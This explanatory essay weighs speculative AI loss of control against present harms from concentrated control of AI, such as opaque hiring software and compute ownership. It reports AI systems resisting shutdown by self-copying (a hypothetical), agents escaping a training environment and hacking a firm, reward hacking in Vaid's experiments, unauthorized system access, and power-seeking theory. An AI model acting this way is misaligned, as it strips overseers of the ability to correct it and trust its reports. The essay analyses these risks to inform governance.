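# Weighing speculative AI catastrophe against present-day AI harm in governance priorities

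## The two risks and the terms in which they are compared

People who make or study policy for artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its many possible harms deserve money, law and attention first. Much of that disagreement concerns two risks. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. At its worst this would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The other is control asymmetry, the gap between the few who can direct, inspect and withhold AI systems and the many who are subject to them. People who would put control asymmetry first often call its harm certain and loss of control speculative. "Certain" and "speculative" are both ambiguous, and "risk" also needs careful definition.

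### One scenario of each kind

Suppose a company gives an AI system a budget and access to its computers so that the system can improve the company's software. Engineers find that it has been using computing time on a project nobody requested, and they prepare a corrected version. But training has left the system with a tendency to avoid interruptions to its unfinished work, and it has already copied itself to rented machines abroad, under accounts the engineers do not know about. The copy would keep working even if they switched off the original. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international expert assessment, lists the abilities a system would need for this as evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting attempts at shutdown. The system would not need to be malicious or conscious.

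A milder incident has already happened. Singal reports in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that in July 2026 a group of agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped a training environment at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and hacked an outside firm. OpenAI didn't notice until the firm told it. The incident differs from the scenario above because it stayed contained.

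Suppose an employer screens job applications with a program rented from a vendor. A bookkeeper applies, the program ranks her below the cut-off, and she gets a form letter. Neither she nor the employer can find out what counted against her, because the vendor keeps the program's workings secret, and nobody in the personnel office has the authority to review the decision. The next three firms she tries rent the same program. *Artificial Power*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, describes this problem more generally. It says that the automated systems used in banking, hiring and criminal justice are often invisible to the people they judge, who cannot challenge the result. The Boston Globe's *AI's future worries us. So does AI's present* (2023) gives a real case with higher stakes. Randal Quran Reid of Atlanta spent nearly a week in jail after a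 facial recognition system wrongly linked him to thefts in a state he had never visited.

The two risks differ in whether people control the AI. The bookkeeper's program may be working exactly as its owners wish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI can shift power among people without acting independently. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell made much the same distinction in 2014, writing that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it and its long-term effects on whether anyone can.

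The distinction between the two risks depends on how control is defined. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize writers on loss of control for rarely explaining what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and conclude that one party can lose control while another keeps it. By that definition, the bookkeeper has lost some control and the employer has not, so present-day harm begins to count as loss of control. Most of the literature uses the phrase more narrowly, for cases in which human oversight of the AI system itself fails, and the comparison is meaningful only in that sense.

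Even in the narrow sense, loss of control need not mean extinction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm, but less than the economic threshold the US government uses to classify an event as national in scale. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and containing it is difficult and may be very costly. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and it is the only existential degree. The July 2026 episode looks like a deviation.

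"Control asymmetry" has no settled usage. Surveys of AI risk tend to use the term "power centralization". *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) has a category called "power", meaning the concentration of military, economic or political power in whoever possesses or controls AI. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) uses the similar phrase "accountability asymmetry" for a different idea, that a bad decision can ruin a human operator's career, while an AI system that makes the same decision has nothing to lose. Control asymmetry also depends on more than how many firms own the technology. If fifty vendors sold fifty secret screening programs, the bookkeeper would have more chances of a job but no better means of contesting a refusal.

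The term "systemic risk" does not separate the two risks either. In finance it usually means the collapse of a whole financial system through connected failures. The European Union's AI Act ties it to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models and to harm that can spread widely from them. Using the Act's definition, Uuk and colleagues sorted 86 academic papers into 13 categories, including loss of control and concentrated power. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) includes monoculture among its mechanisms. In a monoculture, so many institutions adopt a single model that its faults appear everywhere at once, as happened on a small scale with the bookkeeper's four refusals from one program.

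### How the dispute began, and how it came back

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. On May 30 another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, released a one-sentence statement, signed by many academics and technology executives, that called the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers who worked on AI's social harms objected to the letter and then to the statement. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) summarizes their complaint that speculative risks were drawing attention away from harm the industry was already doing. In a Boston Globe article, research fellows at the Center for AI Safety took the future risks seriously but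 disliked hearing them presented as overriding other concerns. They cited Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who had just left Google. An interviewer asked Hinton why he had not spoken up in 2020, when Google fired the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and he answered that her concerns were less "existentially serious" than the prospect of AI taking over.

International AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 concentrated on safety. At the 2025 Paris summit policymakers moved away from existential risk. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) welcomed the change because AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. That argument was soon outdated. By the autumn of 2026 agents were writing much of the code that programmers used to write, the July hacking episode was public, and the dispute had resumed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the AI company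 Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) replied that such warnings distract from job losses and environmental damage, and that the people behind the machines are the ones to worry about. Commentators also disagreed about the motives behind the warnings. In AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that the public was choosing between believing that the danger is real and imminent and believing that the warnings are a ploy. They proposed a third possibility, that the warnings are sincere but mistaken. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* attacked the habit of quoting a p(doom),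 a personal probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe, but still predicted that governments and criminals would do serious damage with AI as a tool.

### Probability, consequence and evidence

Engineers had to compare rare disasters with everyday losses long before AI made the problem fashionable, and their standard account of risk comes from the nuclear industry. According to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each scenario *s* therefore comes with a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the complete list:

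R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Such a list would need at least three entries for loss of control, one for each degree of severity. It would need many more for control asymmetry, ranging from a few mistaken job rejections to one firm's program deciding who works in a whole trade.

A list is awkward to rank, so analysts often boil it down to the expected loss, which is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size and then added up:

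E = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

A plant with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000 people has an expected loss of ten deaths a year, and so does a plant that reliably kills ten people every year. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to call that number "the risk", because the first plant kills nobody in almost every year but could kill 10,000 people in a single accident. They allowed the calculation but warned that it throws away a great deal of information.

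In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) applies to AI the rule that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Multiplying the probability of a failure by the number of deaths it would cause explains this rule. An accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10,000 people has an expected toll of 10 deaths. If the accident would kill 100,000 people instead, its probability would have to fall to 1 in 10,000 for the expected toll to stay the same.

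The calculation also needs common units, and the two AI risks are not measured in them. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, from an engineering textbook, notes that analysts usually state probabilities per unit of time, such as a year. A p(doom) often has no stated period, or one of a decade or more. The damage differs in kind too, since extinction is measured in lives, while the bookkeeper has lost a wage and Reid lost a week of freedom. Kaplan and Garrick allowed for several kinds of damage to be recorded separately, but combining them into a single total requires somebody to decide how many weeks in jail equal a death.

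The basic list leaves out how well anyone knows the probabilities on it. For example, you might give a 50% probability to heads for a coin that has landed heads in half of 10,000 tosses, and the same probability to the plaintiff winning a foreign court case about which you know only that there are two parties. The probabilities are equal even though you have a long record for the coin and almost no information about the case. In *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) write this as P(A|K₁) = P(A|K₂), meaning that an event A can have the same probability given two very different bodies of background knowledge, K₁ and K₂. Strength of evidence, in this sense, is a third dimension alongside probability and consequence.

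Not every theorist thinks the strength of the knowledge behind a probability needs separate treatment. Kaplan and Garrick handled it within probability theory by replacing the single number *p* with a spread of possible frequencies, which is wide where knowledge is poor. Others hold that a probability already expresses everything a person believes, including their ignorance, and that the only problem is measuring it well. Flage and colleagues grant that this can work when the person who estimates a risk also makes the decision. But in public policy an analyst gives the estimate to a politician, who must decide without being able to tell from a bare "5%" whether it rests on data or on a strong assumption. This problem seems to apply to AI, where the people quoting probabilities are seldom the people passing laws.

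The UN's climate panel rates the probability of an outcome separately from confidence in the finding. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines "likelihood" as a probability, so that "very unlikely", for example, means 0–10%. "Confidence" depends on the quality of the evidence and on how far experts agree, and authors must not interpret it as a probability. They also must not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they do not know. Where scientists understand a process poorly, authors give no confidence level and instead report something like "limited evidence, low agreement". AI governance often uses cruder tools, such as the risk matrices described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which some developers use in their safety policies. These matrices sort risks by likelihood and impact,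 and neither axis records how good the evidence is.

### What "speculative" and "certain" can mean

AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* refers to "speculative doomsday predictions". "Speculative" can mean that an event is improbable, that the evidence about it is poor, or that it has not happened yet. Critics have said all three about loss of control, and Bristow and colleagues record each claim, but the claims are different. Twenty heads in a row from a fair coin is improbable (about one in a million), and the evidence for that figure is excellent. In 2019 a report from a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. No such pandemic was under way, yet the warning was neither far-fetched nor badly supported. A screening program that nobody has audited very probably turns away some good applicants,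 even though nobody has data on that harm.

It is easy to confuse a lack of testable evidence for a risk with a low probability. The Los Angeles Times column relies on Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND, who calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because they rest on assumptions that nobody can test. This criticism is about evidence and leaves the probability open. Vermeer and his RAND colleagues had concluded that extinction could not be ruled out. The column's verdict that AI is not about to extinguish humanity therefore depends on a separate argument, that the routes RAND studied (nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate) all require human action and run into serious obstacles. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* is more careful on this point. It calls the risk unquantifiable and adds that dismissing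 it would be unwise. If nobody can quantify the risk, calling it negligible is no better supported than estimating it at 10%.

"Certain" is also ambiguous. It can mean that some harm is occurring, or that somebody knows how large the harm is. Reid's week in jail shows that facial recognition has caused harm, but it is almost no evidence of how much. Measuring that would take a count of wrongful arrests and an estimate of how many the police would have made without the software. A harm can also be certain and small. If an audit showed that a program wrongly rejects three applicants a year, no one could call that harm speculative, but few people would make it a national priority. The gravest versions of control asymmetry, meanwhile, are not certain. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues, concentrated power does not by itself establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Someone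 has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail, which is the same kind of explanation that critics demand from those who fear loss of control.

The comparison is often described as one between a low-probability catastrophe and a certain harm, but people dispute whether the probability of losing control of AI is low. Expert views on its likelihood vary widely, according to Inside Privacy. Bristow and colleagues regard this as one of the root differences between the groups, since one expects that continued development will eventually produce agents nobody can control and the other thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% would be too high for the climate panel's "very unlikely" band. People can also agree on the overall probability but disagree about how they reach it. One person may give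 a 10% chance that anyone builds such agents this decade and a 50% chance that they escape control if built, while another may reverse the two figures. Both arrive at 5%, but the first should watch how fast AI improves, while the second has more reason to ask whether the methods for controlling it work.

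## The case for putting loss of control first

People who would put loss of control first argue that highly capable AI systems might permanently take power from humans, and they give reasons for dealing with that possibility before harms that are already happening. They need not think loss of control is the most likely outcome.

### The argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out one of the best-known versions in 2021 as six claims, which Thorstad quotes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) before criticizing them. Condensed to four, they are:

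1. People will probably soon build AI systems that are more capable than themselves and can plan and act on their own.
2. Those systems may have goals that differ from the ones their makers intended.
3. Many different goals would give a system reason to acquire resources and resist correction.
4. If such a system succeeded in taking power, people could not take it back.

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), Bales describes two feedback loops that could quickly produce such systems. AI tools help researchers build better AI, and profitable AI attracts money for more research. Diminishing returns could weaken both loops.

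Goals can go wrong because training usually rewards a measurable stand-in for what people want. In a simulated garden that Thorstad mentions, an agent rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view learned to put a bucket over its head. Goals can also go wrong when circumstances change. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys became plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

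The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would have reasons to acquire resources and resist correction. Money and computing power help with almost any goal, and a system cannot pursue any goal once it is switched off. A system told to find a cancer drug would therefore have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, even if it placed no value on surviving.

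Loss of control matters only if people hand over enough power, and Nielsen (2025) argues that they already hand over a good deal in *ASI existential risk*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at almost any cognitive task). Trading programs contributed to a 2010 crash in which markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. Nielsen also doubts that anyone could now turn off Facebook, because so many powerful interests depend on it. But the markets soon recovered, so the crash is better evidence that people delegate power than that they can't take it back.

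This argument depends on all four claims being true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%.

### Four grounds for priority

The case for putting a risk first requires more than evidence that the risk is real. It usually rests on how large the harm would be, whether it could be reversed, how long safety research takes, and how neglected the problem is.

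The simplest argument for putting loss of control first is scale. About eight billion people are alive, and the worst outcome would kill or permanently disempower all of them. Even a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to eight million expected deaths.

Irreversibility matters because governments mostly deal with new technology by letting people use it and fixing problems as they appear. Nielsen thinks this has worked for thousands of inventions, and gives the treaty that protected the ozone layer as an example. But it works only if people can still fix the problems, and they couldn't after an AI takeover. By contrast, an employer can drop a faulty screening program after an audit and reconsider the applicants it rejected.

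Safety research would also have to produce its methods before the dangerous systems arrive, and science can be slow. Nielsen compares this to climate change, about which leading scientists in the early twentieth century reached opposite conclusions from different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. If AI safety took that long, research that began at the first emergency would finish far too late. This argument depends on how much time is left, though. If the systems are two years away, a ten-year research program won't help, and the need for lead time becomes a reason to slow AI development.

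The argument that loss of control should come first because it is neglected has weakened. Thorstad points out that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million in 2024 for work on existential risk from AI, a year after the British prime minister convened an international summit on the subject. This funding doesn't refute Nielsen's narrower argument that AI companies pay for safety work that makes their products easier to sell, leaving work that nobody can sell, such as keeping dangerous technologies from spreading, underfunded.

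Concern about AI extinction does not depend on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, although critics often associate the two. Many longtermists consider AI the leading source of existential risk this century, and Thorstad argues that doubts about AI risk therefore weaken the case for longtermism. But someone who gives no weight to people not yet born can still count eight billion deaths. The people alive at the time would be the ones who could not correct the mistake, who needed the research in time, and who had underfunded it. Future generations affect how much worse extinction is than a near miss. A disaster that kills 99% of people is almost as bad as one that kills everybody if future generations count for nothing, but it may be far less bad if they do count, because the survivors could rebuild.

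### What people have observed

Researchers can already observe AI systems breaking the rules people give them, on a small scale. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test. When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave teams of agents a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a cheat that had passed the tests, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

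Detecting cheating did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbors' work, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

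These results support the claim that AI behavior can depart from what people asked for, and they suggest that testing one system by itself can miss the problem. They are much weaker evidence that AI seeks power. The team instructions included a sentence stating that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, so many of them may have taken it as permission. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, every agent followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems.

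Incidents have also occurred outside such experiments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests, after a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Loss of control has not come near causing a catastrophe so far, but it is hard to know why. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk from misalignment, meaning AI goals or behavior that people did not intend, was low for the models the company had in July 2026. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned without anyone noticing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at the evaluation group METR, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes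 settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review of Anthropic's written case was fairly light, and they did not test the models. Still, if they are right, the main reason the risk has been low will stop applying as the models improve.

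### What forecasters extrapolate

Estimates of how soon that happens rely on extrapolation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took METR's measurements of how long a programming task AI can complete and extended the trend to the point where a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier and was somewhat more confident in them because its modeling and evidence had improved.

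AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, perhaps less than a year away, though the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

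The forecasts have moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A few months later, one forecaster in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts that shift by years within twelve months are a poor basis for choosing a particular date but a better one for planning as though systems more capable than people could arrive within a few years, which is all the argument requires. However, they cover only what AI will be able to do, not what it will try to do.

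### Does useful power mean a bid for power?

No experiment or trend line shows that a very capable system would try to disempower humanity. That part of the argument rests on theory, which Thorstad thinks is inadequate. Money would be useful for many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, an AI system might not pursue power even if power would be useful to it, and a system that did pursue power might not pursue enough to disempower everyone. Disaster requires a system that cares so little about the consequences that it would accept permanently disempowering humanity to achieve its goals.

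Small misalignments don't establish that. A system that slightly overvalued people's drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad also thinks that modern language models understand instructions too well to make the crudest mistakes. Stuart Russell once imagined a system that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumors to run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it rejected the plan for the right moral reasons. That is more reassuring about what the model understands than about what such systems do. Many of Vaid's agents broke the rule against cheating even though it was in their instructions.

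Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues did the best-known work in 2021. They define the power an agent has in a state *s* roughly as how well it could expect to do from there onward, whatever its goals turn out to be:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here *R(s)* is the reward for being in state *s*, and *V** is the most reward the agent could collect from that point on. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, is how much weight the agent gives later rewards. *E* is the average over the different sets of rewards the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite as *γ* approaches 1.

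Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of assigning the rewards. A toy case shows why this matters for shutdown. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places, in either of which it can stay forever. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three final states in six ways. In four of them, the highest reward is in the room, so the agent does best by avoiding shutdown.

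Thorstad replies by replacing the single "off" state with ten states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep and from which it can never return to the room. The highest reward is now in one of these states in ten cases out of twelve, so the same reasoning predicts that most agents will go there and stay. If that prediction is right, designers have an easy way to make AI safe. But if a sensible agent would see that counting sheep is much the same as being off, we can't predict what it will do from the number of options.

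Thorstad also objects to treating every assignment of rewards as a realistic possibility. Most ways of shuffling a decent person's values would produce a criminal, but that doesn't mean the person came close to becoming one. Upbringing shapes people's values, just as training shapes an AI system's.

This criticism seriously weakens the claim that power-seeking follows from almost no assumptions. It leaves open whether the training that companies actually use produces dangerous goals, a question experiments may answer better than theorems. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish their conclusion, and adds that the current level of policy interest requires an equally strong argument. Someone who puts loss of control first can accept the criticism but reject that standard, by arguing that a modest probability is enough when the harm is so large.

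### How much power would it take?

Bales grants for the sake of argument that AI systems will gain a lot of power, but argues that people would not necessarily lose theirs. When a researcher cures cancer, both the researcher and the patients become able to do more. The inference from powerful AI to powerless people confuses this kind of power, the ability to achieve things, with power over somebody else.

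AI systems might seek power over people, either to use their labor or to stop them from interfering. But a system would have reason to do so only if it were strong enough to dominate people yet weak enough to need their labor or be threatened by their resistance. Even then, trade might serve it better than force, because people would fight back and would have AI systems of their own.

A more direct danger comes from what Bales calls broadly scoped goals. A system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit of time or method, could always use more of the world's resources, while one asked for advice on a single stock trade within the next minute has little use for them. The first system might take what people need to live, even if ruling them was not one of its goals. In a milder version, people keep most of the Earth and AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy, so humanity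 lives well but has no say in most of what civilization becomes.

Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are far more capable than people and pursue goals without limit, but that the arguments for those assumptions are speculative. Since 2024, capabilities have grown quickly and companies have handed much more work to AI agents, but there is far less evidence that AI systems acquire limitless goals. Vaid's agents broke a rule to pass a test on one programming problem, which is a very narrow goal.

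### Too vague to act on?

Another complaint is that accounts of AI catastrophe don't explain how a clever machine would lead to the end of the world. Writers in Breakthrough Journal, who have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental disaster, want to see the pathways and assumptions. They expect the new risks to look much like old ones, and remedies to be more available than either side supposes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests that a proper account would need to show an initial failure having serious effects in the world, those effects spreading, and both intervention and recovery failing. Each step needs its own evidence. Extinction is especially hard to explain, because people live in so many places and circumstances that some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster.

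Many accounts deserve this criticism, and Nielsen, who takes the risk very seriously, agrees that much of the writing is alarmist and has outright holes. But breaking the story into steps also makes it useful, because blocking any essential step lowers the risk along that path. Vaid's results already suggest two practical measures: testing agents in groups as well as individually, and having honest agents post warnings. Nielsen also argues that nobody can describe in advance what a system far more intelligent than people would do. That may be true, but the same argument could defend a bad theory as easily as a good one.

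Nielsen's main reply is that the underlying danger is the power superintelligence would give whoever or whatever wields it, and that the argument over rogue machines misses this. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including trained scientists, and its leaders worked on chemical and biological weapons to bring about the apocalypse. They killed people but fell far short of their aim. An obedient superintelligence could give a similar group the competence they lacked. Companies can train their systems to refuse such requests, but other groups can remove the restrictions or build systems without them. Nielsen therefore thinks it is a mistake to dismiss existential risk merely because rogue AI seems implausible.

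Nielsen respects most the objection that institutions would respond, for instance by policing dangerous materials, and would have AI to help them. Nielsen replies that they may not have time. Experts can also misjudge what a new technology will do, as Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, did when he assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

If Nielsen is right, Thorstad's doubts about machines' goals are not enough to dismiss the risk, because people can supply the destructive goals. But this also changes what deserves priority, because the danger Nielsen describes is largely outside loss of control in the narrow sense. A cult whose AI does exactly what it is told has not lost control of it. Nielsen also argues that work on control can make things worse. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and its success helped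 start a race toward superintelligence. Nielsen accepts that keeping control of AI may well be useful, but would judge safety work by whether it makes AI companies more powerful or builds everyone else's capacity.

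## The case for putting control asymmetry first

Nielsen fears what people could do with a superintelligence that obeyed them. Those who would put control asymmetry first have a similar worry about existing AI, because it serves the companies and governments that run it. They argue that the harm has begun, that a court or a reporter could find its victims, and that governments already know some ways to reduce it. They also expect the harm to become harder to reduce, because whoever controls AI can use the power it brings to keep control.

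### How the gap could sustain itself

The argument describes a loop:

1. Only a few organizations can afford the computing power that the most capable AI needs.
2. Those organizations alone can see how their systems behave.
3. Employers, public agencies and individuals come to depend on the systems.
4. The people subject to the systems cannot inspect them, refuse them or appeal against the results.
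5. The owners gain money and information, which they use to win political influence and protect their position.

In the bookkeeper's case, the vendor earns its fee whether or not its scores are right. It can spend part of the fee lobbying against a law that would make it explain the scores, and the bookkeeper has no comparable means of lobbying for that law. But the asymmetry reinforces itself only if the vendor's lobbying works.

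Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard professor, thinks a version of this has already happened with the internet. In *They steal our data, they steal our democracy* (2026), she blames a small group of corporate leaders for the decline of democracy around the world. According to HuffPost's *Pedro Sánchez ha comprendido la emergencia democrática*, President Bill Clinton's administration decided in 1997 that online businesses should regulate themselves, and from 2002 Google learned to turn the traces of people's searches into predictions of their behavior, which it sold to advertisers. Zuboff calls this kind of business "surveillance capitalism" and argues that it depended on secrecy, because users might have objected and legislators might have stepped in. She regards generative AI as a second phase, in which governments are again leaving a historic technology to private companies.

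The claim about political influence is the hardest part of the loop to prove. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, accuse leading AI companies of rent-seeking, which means profiting from political influence at society's expense. They point to lobbying, and to subsidies and national security contracts that favor certain firms. Size may bring influence even without lobbying. According to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, seven established AI companies account for more than 35% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so a law that hurt them would also hurt many people's savings. These are reasons for governments to regulate the companies lightly, but they don't show which laws governments would otherwise have passed. The European Union adopted its strict data protection law in 2016, even though Google and Facebook were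 already among the richest companies in the world.

### Who has the computing power

The evidence on the cost and ownership of computing is much better. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI puts the upfront cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion.

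Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. To add up different chips, it converts each into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the example of a Google chip that performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100s.

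However, the companies that own AI chips don't always use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to smaller developers and to other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what people see on Instagram.

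That could change quickly. Epoch AI imagines two leading developers that start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. Their share after *t* years would be:

share = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

It would reach about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration. Companies were already on course to spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers, and nobody knows whether they can keep increasing that spending.

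The five owners also compete with each other for customers, and even the leading developers depend on rivals. Anthropic, for example, agreed in 2026 to rent an entire data center from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. But this competition still gives the bookkeeper no way to contest a refusal.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, argues that open models don't solve the problem, even though anyone can download and run one. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, she grants that they are useful, for instance to a company that wants to keep its data on its own machines. But developers still need huge amounts of data, labor and infrastructure, and the big companies keep their distribution networks and their power to set standards. Her argument applies more strongly to building AI than to using it. An employer that runs a downloaded model no longer has to worry that a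 vendor will withdraw it, but the bookkeeper still can't find out why the model rejected her unless the employer chooses to tell her.

### Firms and states

Whittaker sees two centers of power in AI, the United States and China. American platform companies grew out of the commercial internet. China kept those companies out of its market and built its own platforms under top-down state control. She says everyone else is anxious about sovereignty. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of the AI computing power installed since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%. States also try to withhold computing power from one another. US export controls limit the chips China can buy, though Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025.

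Private companies have overtaken public institutions as owners of AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that governments' and universities' share had shrunk, and Human Progress, quoting a summary of the same research, puts industry's share at about 40% in 2019 and 80% in 2025. Governments can still rent AI they don't own.

The difference between firms and states matters because they have different powers over people and call for different remedies. A company can raise its prices or cut off a customer, but a state can jail people, deport them or stop their benefits, and they usually can't switch to another state. Competition law might give employers more choice of screening programs, but breaking up the vendor of a border control system would not help a migrant if the border agency could still turn her away without giving a reason. She would need a right to an explanation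 and a court that could enforce it.

### What outsiders can see and contest

AI companies have become more secretive, at least by one measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Developers disclosed the least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models after release. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added new questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

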